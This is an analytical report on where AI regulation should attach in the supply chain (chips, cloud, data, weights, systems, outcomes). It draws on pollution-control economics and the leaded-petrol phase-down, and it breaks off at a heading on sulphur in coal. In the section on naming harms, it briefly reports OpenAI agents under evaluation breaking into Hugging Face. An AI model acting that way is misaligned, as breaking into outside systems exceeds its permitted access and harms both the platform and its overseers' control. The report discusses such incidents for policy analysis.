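# Where in the AI supply chain should regulation attach? Lessons from pollution control

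## The AI supply chain and where a rule can attach

The "point of regulation" is the stage of a supply chain at which a legal duty attaches. A government that wants to cut carbon dioxide from cars can put a duty on the refinery that makes the petrol, the firm that builds the car, or the driver. These options differ in cost, in how many people or firms the government has to monitor, and in how easy the rule is to evade. Governments face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI). An AI product depends on chip factories, data centres, large collections of text and images, a training run and often several companies' software, and a law could attach to any of these. Economists have studied the pollution version of this problem since at least the 1970s, so AI policy can draw on a good deal of existing work.

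Suppose someone copies a colleague's photograph from a social network, feeds it to a "nudification" app, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and posts the result. Two laws with duties that began in 2026 could apply to that picture, at different stages. One is the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A new prohibition in the Act took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate imagery of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In practice, the firm behind an image generator needs safeguards, and Kitson's *EU ban on AI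 nudification apps takes effect* (2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection.

The American law, the Take It Down Act, applies at the other end of the supply chain. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images without consent, and it requires online platforms to run a removal process (National Law Review, 2026). The criminal provision has been law since May 2025, and the platform duty began on 19 May 2026. Platforms must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request or face penalties (Channels TV, *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the platform duty.

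The European ban can stop an app from making the picture, along with every other picture it would have made, but it does nothing about a real photograph that a former partner leaks. The American act covers both real photographs and fakes, so nobody has to work out which tool produced the image. But its removal duty applies only after the image is public and someone has asked for its removal. CTV News' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes* also reports a fear among free-speech advocates that the law will push platforms to take down inoffensive material. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, adds payment processors, cloud hosts, search engines and AI developers as other places to intervene.

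### From chips to use

The chain starts with the specialised chips needed to train and run large AI models. A few firms design these chips, and even fewer manufacture them. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 per cent. A single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading factories use to print chips. Those shares come from sources published between 2021 and 2024, and the top of the Nvidia range now looks too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, and that nearly four fifths of Google's capacity comes from chips it designed itself. Google's own chips therefore make up roughly a fifth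 of world capacity, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei add to the share that is not Nvidia's.

The chips then go to firms that install them in data centres and, in most cases, rent out computing time. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They are also the chip industry's main customers. Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026) attributes the larger share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to such firms, so chip sales are concentrated among a few sellers and a few big buyers.

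Companies that own computing power do not always rent it out, though. Meta is not a major cloud company, so a duty on cloud providers would miss most of its chips. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon's share of the market for cloud services of all kinds at 26 per cent, Microsoft's at 19 and Google's at 16. SpaceX and the AI developer Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time that quarter, at 3 and 2 per cent, so a list of cloud firms subject to the duty drawn up a year earlier would already need revising.

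Data suppliers are harder to define. Curl and Rozenshtein include large-scale web scrapers, crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and companies such as Scale AI that pay people to label examples. Labelling and data brokerage (the buying and selling of personal records) are concentrated industries, but much of the raw material comes from the open web, which is not concentrated. A definition of "data supplier" broad enough to cover everyone who provides training material would include Wikipedia and individual bloggers.

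A developer then combines data and compute (computing power) in a training run. Training at the frontier is expensive and has high returns to scale, so the leading developers are few and easy to find. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists the best-resourced developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta. Together, these five were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15 per cent.

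Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run it. The number of parties at this stage depends almost entirely on whether the developer publishes the weights. A developer that keeps them on its own servers and sells access may be the only holder. If it releases an open-weight model, anyone may download a copy, and there is no limit on the number of holders. A chip, by contrast, performs a finite number of operations, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, and nobody else can use it while one user takes up all its capacity.

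Other firms often adapt the model before it reaches a customer. A downstream developer might train it further on specialised material (fine-tuning) or build software around it. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) sketches a medical system in which the trained model is adapted using new local data before it is used in the clinic. Adapting a model takes far less capital than training a frontier model from scratch, so many more firms can do it.

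The finished system may contain the work of several organisations. In another of Brown's examples, a company sells British hospitals a tool that reads lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The tool includes a voice-recognition model, bought from a different company, that turns doctors' spoken comments into text for the report. The regulators of medicines, data protection and care quality each have an interest in the product. Brown stresses that every AI system has its own supply chain. Some organisations build everything in-house, some send requests to another firm's model through a programming interface, and some commission a system from a supplier. The firm that puts the system to use is the deployer, and deployers work across the economy, in areas such as hiring, criminal justice, customer service and programming.

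The last stage is use by businesses, public bodies and private individuals. It is the most dispersed, although large platforms sit between many users and the people they affect. A fake image does limited damage until somebody distributes it, and Curl and Rozenshtein describe shops, gig-work sites and social networks as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs.

One company can operate at several of these stages. Google designs chips, rents out computing time, holds a vast store of video through YouTube, trains models and sells finished products. When the stages are split among many firms, people at each one can feel that the problem is someone else's responsibility. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) describes interviews in which developers near the top of the chain thought their components were too general to need ethical scrutiny, while those further down felt unequipped to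 fix the flaws they had inherited. Both groups can keep thinking this way unless a law makes someone responsible.

### Five candidate points

The stages offer five main places to attach a rule.

A rule on data governs what developers and their suppliers may collect, sell or train on. Illinois, for instance, requires companies to get a person's consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, which restricts the training of facial-recognition models.

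A rule on compute attaches to chips, large clusters of them, or the computing time a training run uses. American export controls on advanced chips are an example.

A rule on model weights governs who may hold the trained model, how securely they must keep it, and whether the developer may publish it. Regulation of weights and regulation of data sometimes overlap. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete entire models after egregious misuse of data, which applies the remedy to the weights even though the violation occurred at the data stage.

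An individual algorithm here means one system doing one job, such as a program that ranks job applicants or estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Hundreds of such systems can use the same weights, and a rule at this point can forbid one of them without affecting the rest. The European nudification ban is a rule of this type because it identifies systems by what they generate.

Finally, a rule on outcomes attaches to the results of using AI, such as an image someone published, a loan a bank unlawfully refused, or an injury for which the victim can sue. It applies whichever tool produced the result. Both parts of the Take It Down Act are rules on outcomes.

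### Quantity, party and trigger

A full description of a law specifies three separate things. The regulated quantity is what the rule counts or limits. The obligated party is the person or firm that must comply and answers for failure. The trigger is the fact that brings a party under the rule. People often describe a law as "regulating compute" or "regulating platforms", which covers only part of what it does.

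| Rule | Regulated quantity | Obligated party | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon charge on motor fuel | Tonnes of carbon in the fuel | Refinery or importer | Producing or importing the fuel |
| EU nudification ban | Prohibited imagery that a system can generate | Provider or user of the system | Marketing the system, putting it into service or using it |
| US removal duty | Hours a reported image stays online | Platform | Meeting the legal definition of a "covered platform" |

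The removal duty shows why it helps to keep these apart. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* (2026) explains that a covered platform had to have a working system for requests by the May deadline, even if no one had yet complained. The definition brings the platform under the act, and a valid request then starts the 48-hour clock for one image. Congress could have kept the same clock but put the duty on search engines, or kept the duty on platforms but measured something else, such as how often an image reappears after removal.

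The most common confusion in AI concerns compute. Under a compute threshold, a training run that exceeds a set amount of computation triggers legal duties, but those duties may be to test the model or report accidents. Compute is then only the trigger, and a firm gains nothing by using slightly less of it if it stays above the threshold. A rule can also place duties on someone other than the party whose conduct causes concern. For example, proposals in the United States would require cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers who rent large amounts of computing power, even though the concern is what those customers might do.

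### Upstream and downstream

Upstream means nearer to the raw inputs, and downstream means nearer to use and its effects. Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, illustrates the terms with the US petrol supply chain. Companies around the world extract crude oil, and pipelines and tankers carry it to about 150 US refineries. The petrol then goes to some 390 wholesale racks, the depots where lorries load, and from there to about 105,000 filling stations. The chain ends with more than 244 million registered vehicles. These counts date from around 2010, but the proportions matter more than the exact figures, and there is about one refinery for every 1.6 million vehicles.

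Every link releases some carbon dioxide, but the vast majority comes out of the exhaust. Regulating emissions there would mean dealing with 244 million vehicles. Regulating refineries would involve far fewer parties, but a rule on refineries alone would miss imports, which supplied about 12 per cent of the petrol. More firms extract oil worldwide than own US refineries, so the number of parties rises again further up the chain. Mansur uses a cost model to weigh the savings from supervising fewer parties against the ways of cutting pollution that a rule misses when it applies away from the source.

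Williams (2012), in *Comment on "Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy"*, takes up Mansur's warning that a supply chain has many stages at which a rule could apply, not just the two that "upstream versus downstream" suggests. The meanings of the terms also vary by industry. In petrol, "upstream" usually means the refinery and "downstream" the vehicle, which is also the polluter. In electricity, "upstream" usually means the power station, which is the polluter, and "downstream" the retailer that sells the power. A downstream rule therefore applies where the pollution occurs in petrol, but after that point in electricity. To know what either term implies for a rule, one has to identify where the harm occurs and define the terms relative to that point.

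In AI, too, whether a rule applies upstream or downstream of a harm depends on how the harm is defined. The company Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial-recognition database, which American police forces have searched. If the harm is taking people's pictures without consent, it happens at the data stage, and a ban on police use applies downstream of it. If the harm is police surveillance, the same ban applies where the harm occurs, and a rule requiring consent for photographs applies upstream.

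The first step is therefore to name the harm. The next is to use evidence from pollution control to examine what is lost by regulating at a point removed from that harm, how many parties must be supervised, how they can evade a rule, and what the limits of measurement are. The report then applies these tests to each of the five AI points in turn and brings them together in three complete cases.

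## Naming the harm and finding the stage that settles it

Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to tackle discrimination by automated decision systems. California passed a law in 2025 on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The press has called both landmark AI legislation, and Curl and Rozenshtein worry that legislators will conclude they need only one general AI bill. A legislator who starts from a harm is more likely to put the duty in a useful place, provided it is a definite harm to someone.

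In algorithmic pricing, a shop uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that this can invade privacy, raise prices and discriminate. The privacy harm happens when the shop gathers customers' personal data, even if it never changes a price. The overcharging happens at the till. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares what many customers paid and finds that the higher prices fall mostly on one racial or religious group. A bill "to regulate algorithmic pricing" could target any of these harms, and the best stage at which to impose the duty would differ for each.

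Once the harm is named, we can ask which stage settles whether it happens: the inputs, the building of the model, or its use. One way to tell is to hold everything fixed through a given stage and imagine different things happening afterwards. If the harm occurs in every version, that stage or an earlier one has settled it. If it occurs only in some, a later stage matters.

When Clearview AI scraped people's photographs without consent, the harm was determined at the input stage. The pollution from a training run is also determined there, but counting chips would measure it badly because the damage varies with a data centre's location, energy source and cooling method, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Harm can also occur while a developer is building and testing a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,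 as the independent evaluator METR confirmed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never intended to release, so a duty triggered only by public deployment would have come too late.

### Harms with and without context

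Many harms that legislators discuss depend on how people use a finished system. Curl and Rozenshtein call a harm context-independent if an observer can recognise it without knowing much about the circumstances of use, and context-dependent if it depends on who is using the AI, why, or how the output reaches other people. They suggest that rules on chips, cloud computing and data suit context-independent harms, because nobody has to evaluate particular uses. They think rules on developers, deployers and platforms suit context-dependent harms, because those firms know more about the circumstances of use. They concede that few harms are truly context-independent.

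Child sexual abuse imagery is their clearest case. Producing it is harmful whoever does it and whatever they plan to do next, so a developer can block every such request without losing anything of value. An observer can also recognise the imagery without context, but a rule on chips is a poor way to target it because illustrators use the same chips. Training data is probably the earliest stage at which a rule can single out this harm, followed by the model's outputs. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. Curl and Rozenshtein's suggestion therefore needs qualifying, because a harm that can be recognised without context may still be undetectable at the top of the supply chain.

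Whether fake nudes of real adults are harmful depends on consent, though they look like the same sort of harm. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor counted non-consensual intimate images among the exceptions until a reader pointed out that a model has no information about consent. A model can refuse all of these images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor still think this is a worthwhile trade, and many developers make it. So a rule on the model can make sense for a context-dependent harm if the innocent uses it blocks have little value.

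Phishing is harder because the malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, which the attacker need not show to the model. The email itself might tell someone that a project deadline is close and that they need to open an attachment. Colleagues send each other emails like this every day, and marketing departments send something similar to thousands of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately.

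This argument is weaker when someone asks an AI agent to run the whole campaign, since the model then handles both the fake login page and the email. A careful attacker can divide the work between accounts, but a company that hosts a model can still review hundreds of past requests from one account, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to put numbers on the choice. They multiply two ratios, one for how much harm the misuse does relative to the value of legitimate use, and one for how well the restriction tells them apart. If a restriction completely blocks whatever it catches, their formula reduces to:

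$$\frac{\text{harm prevented}}{\text{value lost}}=\frac{M \times h}{U \times v}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

Here *M* is the number of misuses and *h* the average harm of each, while *U* is the number of legitimate uses and *v* their average value. The share of misuses that the restriction catches is *t*, and *f* is the share of legitimate uses that it blocks by mistake. A result above 1 means the restriction prevents more harm than it costs. (Their prose definition of the second ratio is upside down, but the formula is right.)

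Suppose there is one phishing email for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and each does 50 times as much harm as a legitimate email does good. A filter that catches 80 per cent of the phishing and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of legitimate email scores 0.05 × 8, or 0.4. A score below 1 means the filter does more damage than it prevents. If it wrongly blocks only 2 per cent, the score rises to 2. These figures are invented, but they show how much false alarms matter when misuse is rare. Child abuse imagery has almost no legitimate use to block, so even a mediocre filter scores very high.

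When someone asks a model for help with virology, the context is unclear and the potential harm is huge. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a model's detailed knowledge of the subject could speed up a vaccine or a weapon, depending on who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about biology in general, and so would look ordinary. That point holds however capable the model is. They also argued that the dangerous information was already on the internet, but they were writing about the models of early 2024, so this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

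A chemical example from Anderljung and Hazell shows how little an input rule might catch. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxicity and switched it to reward toxicity. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than known chemical warfare agents. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, and no rule aimed at large computing clusters would have covered it. Anderljung and Hazell favour some limits on access to such programs, because the harm could be severe and later defences are poor. But a toxin must be made before it can poison anyone, and they think steps outside AI, such as requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders, probably matter more.

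Hiring software can lead to biased decisions even when the employer doesn't intend to discriminate. Bias can enter through unrepresentative training data, past prejudice recorded in the data, or the objective the developer sets, all before an employer buys the software. The harm occurs when an applicant loses a job on unlawful grounds. Cleaner data may make that less likely, but whether it happens is settled at the use stage, by who applies and what the employer does with the score.

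This kind of harm can still be very hard to see. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares it to low-dose exposure to a toxic substance. An outright rejection is easy to observe, but a system that consistently ranks certain candidates lower does its damage gradually, over many applications. The evidence is in the employer's combined records, or in the supplier's records across many employers.

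Someone also has to decide what counts as bias. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Testing can show which definitions a system meets, but choosing between them is a political decision. American chemical regulators had a similar problem in the 1970s, when agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies. A 1983 report for the National Academy of Sciences, known as the Red Book, advised them to keep the assessment of a risk separate from the decision about what to do, and that advice applies just as well to hiring software.

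*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but rejects any single rule for where safety measures belong. The cases above support the reply. A block inside the model works well for abuse imagery and tolerably for fake nudes, but it does little about phishing and cannot determine whether an employer discriminates.

### The least-cost avoider

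The party that causes a harm is not always the best one to regulate. Anderljung and Hazell point out that American law lets credit card holders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. It makes sense to place the obligation on these institutions because they can reduce fraud at a reasonable cost, while the thief who uses a stolen card may be impossible to find.

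Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, has a general principle of assigning liability in such cases to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. In AI, this principle often fails to identify a single party. Curl and Rozenshtein imagine a user relying on plausible but false medical information produced by an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medical claims, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that distributed the material could have labelled or filtered it, and the user could have checked it.

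Nobody has a list of what these precautions cost, and the cost of each depends on the others. A warning adds little if the model is already cautious, and a model that hedges every medical statement is less useful to the doctors who pay for it. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest starting with developers and deployers for unpredictable failures such as false statements, and with the user for deliberate misuse. For abuse imagery, they suggest joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover full compensation from any one of the responsible parties.

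Who the cheapest avoider is can depend on who has information. Medical AI may work well in one hospital and badly in another, so even a developer that tested its product carefully may not know how it will perform on a particular ward. The hospital can monitor its performance, but only if it has the necessary information about the system. Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would therefore make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries, but shift the liability to developers that keep that information secret. A developer could then escape liability by disclosing more.

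Even a well-designed rule can fail if records are poor. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* considers an AI doctor whose patient may not follow its instructions. If the medical record separates the AI's errors from the patient's failure to take prescribed tablets, liability for the AI's errors gives the right incentive. If it can't, a payment that makes the AI's provider more careful also insures patients against their own neglect, and there may be no liability rule that gives both the right incentive. Better logs might then achieve more than choosing a different defendant.

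### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

The credit-card example is one of many precedents that AI law could use. Goodman's *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI* reviews proposals to treat AI like nuclear weapons, consumer products, medicines or pollution, and suggests that AI law will have to borrow from many precedents without committing to one. Pollution is especially useful for choosing where to regulate because governments have tried regulating it at so many points, though some of the results carry over to AI better than others.

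The biggest difference between fuel and AI is that a model's capability does not determine its use. Nearly all the carbon in a litre of petrol becomes carbon dioxide when the petrol burns, whether in a lorry or a lawnmower, so measuring the carbon at the refinery is almost as good as measuring emissions at every exhaust. But nobody can tell from testing a new model how many phishing emails or vaccine designs people will produce with it.

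The model may also change after it leaves the developer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider it unlikely that upstream developers can predict and guard against every risk from later modifications. This badly weakens the lesson that a regulator can count an input and ignore what happens downstream. A regulator still saves money by dealing with ten firms instead of ten million users, but in AI the resulting rule is less accurate. Nitrogen oxides are a closer match for AI than carbon is, because the amount an engine emits depends heavily on how it burns its fuel.

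Weights also differ from fuel in that copying them costs almost nothing. A tonne of coal can be burned only once, and a government that caps the total can require a permit for each tonne. Once a model's weights are on thousands of private computers, no one could check compliance with a cap on copies. Fuel rationing is therefore a poor model for regulating weights and a better one for chips, whose capacity is finite.

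AI output is usually the product, whereas smoke is waste. A filter on a power station's chimney removes nothing its customers want, because they are buying electricity. But someone who asks a model for an image or a legal argument wants the output itself. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods from air-pollution research to study AI's effects on health, but stresses that exposure to AI can be beneficial, harmful or both. Moderate use might help people, and extreme use might hurt them.

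A tax on each unit makes sense for soot, but a tax on each unit of a model's output could discourage useful output as well as harmful output. Limits on what a model may write also affect free expression, unlike limits on soot. The economic case for intervening still holds, because the user and the developer do not pay for a fraud victim's loss, just as a power station does not pay for the harm to its neighbours. Data centres' emissions are waste in the ordinary sense, so the lessons from pollution control apply to them in full.

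Pesticides and plastics are closer to AI in that people want the substance that does the damage. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* argues that a product so much a part of daily life becomes extremely hard to remove. PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in raincoats and food packaging, are a worse precedent. Toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont saw signs of harm in rats around 1961, but the company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals had spread into water supplies and people's blood before public research caught up.

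Environmental regulators already deal with irreversible harm, but such harm limits what AI policy can take from carbon markets. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that builds up over many years, so a government that allows too much this year can partly make up for it with a tighter limit later. A tighter rule later can't undo the harm if a fake video misleads voters the day before an election. Fines may still deter the next offender, but Curl and Rozenshtein note that the victims bear the loss first and may lack the money to sue. For harms like these, the rules on dangerous substances are a better guide than carbon trading. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, treats certain chemicals used in the last stage of production much like the finished weapons. But a preventive rule has to anticipate the harm, and because AI has so many uses, the rule will often block harmless ones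 too.

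## What a rule loses by sitting away from the harm

A regulator may have good reason to impose a duty somewhere other than where the harm occurs. Refineries, for example, are far easier to supervise than vehicles, but a rule on refineries may not reward every way of reducing exhaust emissions. Mansur's cost model shows which methods go unrewarded and when that matters.

### Charging for emissions or for inputs

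Consider a firm that burns fuel to make something, such as electricity. Its emissions are

$$E = q \times F \times r$$

where *q* is the firm's output, *F* is the carbon in the fuel for each unit of output, and *r* is the share of that carbon that escapes. An unregulated firm lets all of it escape, so *r* is 1. The firm can cut emissions by producing less, by switching to a cleaner fuel, or by catching the carbon at the end of the pipe, which lowers *r*.

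Now suppose the government charges *t* dollars per tonne. If the charge applies to emissions, the firm pays *tqFr*. If it applies to the carbon in the fuel, the firm pays *tqF*, and *r* has dropped out of the bill. The firm will keep improving its filters until the cost of a further improvement equals the saving on the charge:

$$-\frac{\partial a}{\partial r} = tqF \;\;\text{(charge on emissions)} \qquad\qquad -\frac{\partial a}{\partial r} = 0 \;\;\text{(charge on inputs)}$$

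Here *a* is what the firm spends on abatement, and the left-hand side is the extra cost of lowering *r* slightly. If the charge is on inputs, lowering *r* saves the firm nothing, so it spends nothing on filters.

Suppose a power station burns fuel containing 1,000 tonnes of carbon, the charge is $50 a tonne, and a $20,000 filter would catch 900 tonnes. Under an emissions charge, the filter would cut the station's bill from $50,000 to $5,000, saving more than twice its cost. Under an input charge, the station pays $50,000 with or without the filter, so it has no reason to buy one, even though the filter would cut carbon for about $22 a tonne.

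Firms that pay for emissions use each method until cutting another tonne would cost more than the charge. Firms that pay for inputs have to get the whole reduction from *q* and *F*, where each further tonne costs more to cut than the last. Mansur calls the extra expense AddCost. Suppose the government wants a cut of 100 tonnes, and firms can use cleaner fuel, filters or both. With either method, the first tonne costs almost nothing to cut, and the cost rises steadily to $100 for the hundredth. Firms that can profit from both methods will cut 50 tonnes with each and spend $2,500 in total. Firms that can profit only from cleaner fuel will use it for all 100 tonnes and spend $5,000, so AddCost is $2,500.

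An input charge also gives nobody a reason to invent a better filter, so its disadvantage may grow over time. A regulator who finds few of today's filters worth having may therefore underestimate what an input rule gives up.

### The best stage

Supervision costs money too. If *n(v)* is the number of parties at stage *v* of the supply chain, and *k* is the yearly cost of supervising one of them, the best stage is the one with the lowest total:

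$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\,\big[\text{AddCost}(v) + n(v)\times k\big]$$

AddCost is zero at the stage where the pollution occurs, and Mansur expects it to grow as the rule moves away from that stage in either direction. The number of regulated parties can rise or fall with the same move. If a pollutant has fewer sources than fuel suppliers, regulating the sources keeps AddCost at zero and also means regulating fewer parties.

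In the petrol chain the two terms pull against each other. Suppose that regulating the 150 US refineries forgoes $1 billion of abatement a year (an invented figure). Regulating vehicles forgoes nothing but means supervising 244 million of them, so it wins only if

$$k < \frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{244{,}000{,}000 - 150} \approx \$4.10$$

| Yearly cost of supervising one party | Total cost at refineries | Total cost at vehicles |
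|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.00 billion | $0.24 billion |
| $4 | $1.00 billion | $0.98 billion |
| $20 | $1.00 billion | $4.88 billion |

About $4 a year would not pay for much of an inspection. The formula wrongly assumes that a refinery costs no more to supervise than a car, but the error barely changes the result. If each refinery cost $100,000 a year to supervise, the break-even would rise only to $4.16.

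The best stage to regulate also changes as monitoring gets cheaper. If a new sensor cut the cost of monitoring each vehicle from $20 to $3, vehicles would become the better choice, even if the pollution stayed the same. Mansur thinks technology may one day make it feasible to regulate some 250 million vehicles. A law that permanently fixes the point of regulation could therefore be outdated 20 years later, even if it chose the best stage when it passed.

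For petrol, $1 billion is probably far too high, because nearly all the carbon reaches the air whichever vehicle burns the fuel. Refineries can keep some of it out of the air by making more asphalt, but Williams finds no cost advantage in regulating at the source of emissions until carbon capture becomes economically viable. Williams also sees a political advantage in regulating refineries. Legislators often exempt older cars from emissions rules, which would be much harder if the rule applied to the fuel.

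Two other supposed drawbacks of upstream charges look weak. Mansur finds that when one monopolist sells to another and nobody can change *r*, the final price is the same whichever of them pays the charge, which weakens the objection that each company in the chain will add its own mark-up. Research on American alcohol taxes found that people cut their drinking more in response to a tax already in the shelf price than to one added at the till. A charge on refineries would show up in the price at the pump, so the worry that drivers will ignore a charge they never see looks weak too.

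A government can also try to recover the lost abatement by paying for it. Fuel suppliers still face the charge, but a factory that filters its smoke earns credits, which it can sell to them. The regulator has to estimate what the factory would have emitted without the credits. Suppose it would have emitted 100,000 tonnes, but the regulator estimates 120,000. The factory spends $1.5 million on equipment that brings emissions down to 80,000. At $50 a tonne, the real reduction of 20,000 tonnes is worth $1 million, but the factory receives credits for 40,000 tonnes, worth $2 million. The factory profits from a project that costs more than it is worth, and the 20,000 surplus credits let someone else pollute. Firms whose emissions are overestimated are the most eager to join, so Mansur warns that credits can raise both costs and emissions.

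All of this assumes that using less of the input reduces the pollution. Williams points out that it may not, because a firm might switch from a regulated input to an unregulated one that pollutes just as much. Besides the useful things that firms have no reason to do, which AddCost measures, a regulator has to worry about useless things that firms do to comply. How serious that problem is depends on how closely the input tracks the damage, which has varied widely in the history of fuel regulation.

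### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s as a cheap way to raise octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. By 1985 vehicles burning leaded fuel produced an estimated 80 per cent of the lead in American air, according to *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), an article in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) magazine *EPA Journal*. Petroleum does not naturally contain lead, so any lead that refineries left out of petrol could not come out of an exhaust.

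The first rules applied further downstream and had the different purpose of protecting catalytic converters, which remove other pollutants from exhaust gas. Lead destroys these converters, and most new cars had them from the 1975 model year. The EPA therefore made petrol stations offer unleaded fuel and required these cars to have inlets that fitted only unleaded nozzles (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*).

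Leaded petrol was about seven cents a gallon cheaper than unleaded, and by 1985 about 16 per cent of the drivers who should have used unleaded were filling up with leaded. Inspectors suspected some stations of dispensing leaded petrol through the narrow nozzles meant for unleaded. At least 28 per cent of vehicles had major emission controls that had been tampered with. A rule on how cars are built covers the vehicle as it leaves the factory, but owners can change the vehicle afterwards, much as a downstream developer can change an AI model.

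The EPA also limited lead at the refinery, and needed two attempts to choose the right quantity to regulate. From 1979 it limited the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, leaded and unleaded together. A refiner could comply by making more unleaded petrol while leaving its leaded petrol unchanged, or even adding more lead to it. Total lead still fell, but partly because drivers were replacing old cars anyway.

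In 1982 the EPA switched to a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. This did not cap total lead either, since that also depended on how much leaded petrol people bought. The agency had expected sales to shrink as old cars disappeared, but drivers kept putting leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded, and it still made up more than 40 per cent of sales in 1985. The EPA then cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. It banned lead in petrol from 1996.

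Once the limit fell to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon, a driver who put leaded gasoline in a car that required unleaded released less than a tenth as much lead as before. That was still enough lead to ruin the car's catalytic converter, so the refinery rule did much more to reduce lead than to reduce the other pollutants the converter controlled.

Refiners had several ways to replace the lost octane. Newell and Rogers report that about 40 per cent of it came from isomerisation, which rearranges the molecules in the fuel, and about a third from other additives. All of these methods let refiners take lead out, so the EPA did not need to care which they used. It could even let a refinery that beat the limit sell its surplus to one that was struggling to meet it. The refinery's location made little difference to the harm because people burned the petrol all over the country. Newell and Rogers estimate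 that trading, together with the right to save credits for later, saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

The EPA forecast that in 1986 the cost to refiners would be $608 million and the benefits would be $1.9 billion. It expected 172,000 fewer children to have blood lead above the level at which doctors should investigate. The $1.9 billion excluded any effect on adults' blood pressure, for which the evidence was new.

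*Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2020) reports that lead in American petrol fell by 99 per cent between 1975 and 1990. Newell and Rogers attribute about 36 per cent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead, to the refinery limits. Most of the rest came from the replacement of old cars with cars that needed unleaded fuel because of the exhaust rules. Lead is good evidence that an upstream rule can work, but a downstream rule also contributed a lot to the decline.

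Later research suggests that the EPA underestimated the benefits of cutting lead in fuel. American stock-car races were exempt from restrictions on leaded fuel and used it until 2007. Hollingsworth and Rudik, whose study Aldy and colleagues review, compared places near the racetracks with places further away, before and after the races switched to unleaded fuel. They estimate that the races had caused about 4,500 early deaths a year in the host counties and their neighbours. The EPA had predicted that its 1985 rule would prevent about 5,000 deaths a year in the whole country, although it counted only white men aged 40 to 59.

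### Sulphur in coal

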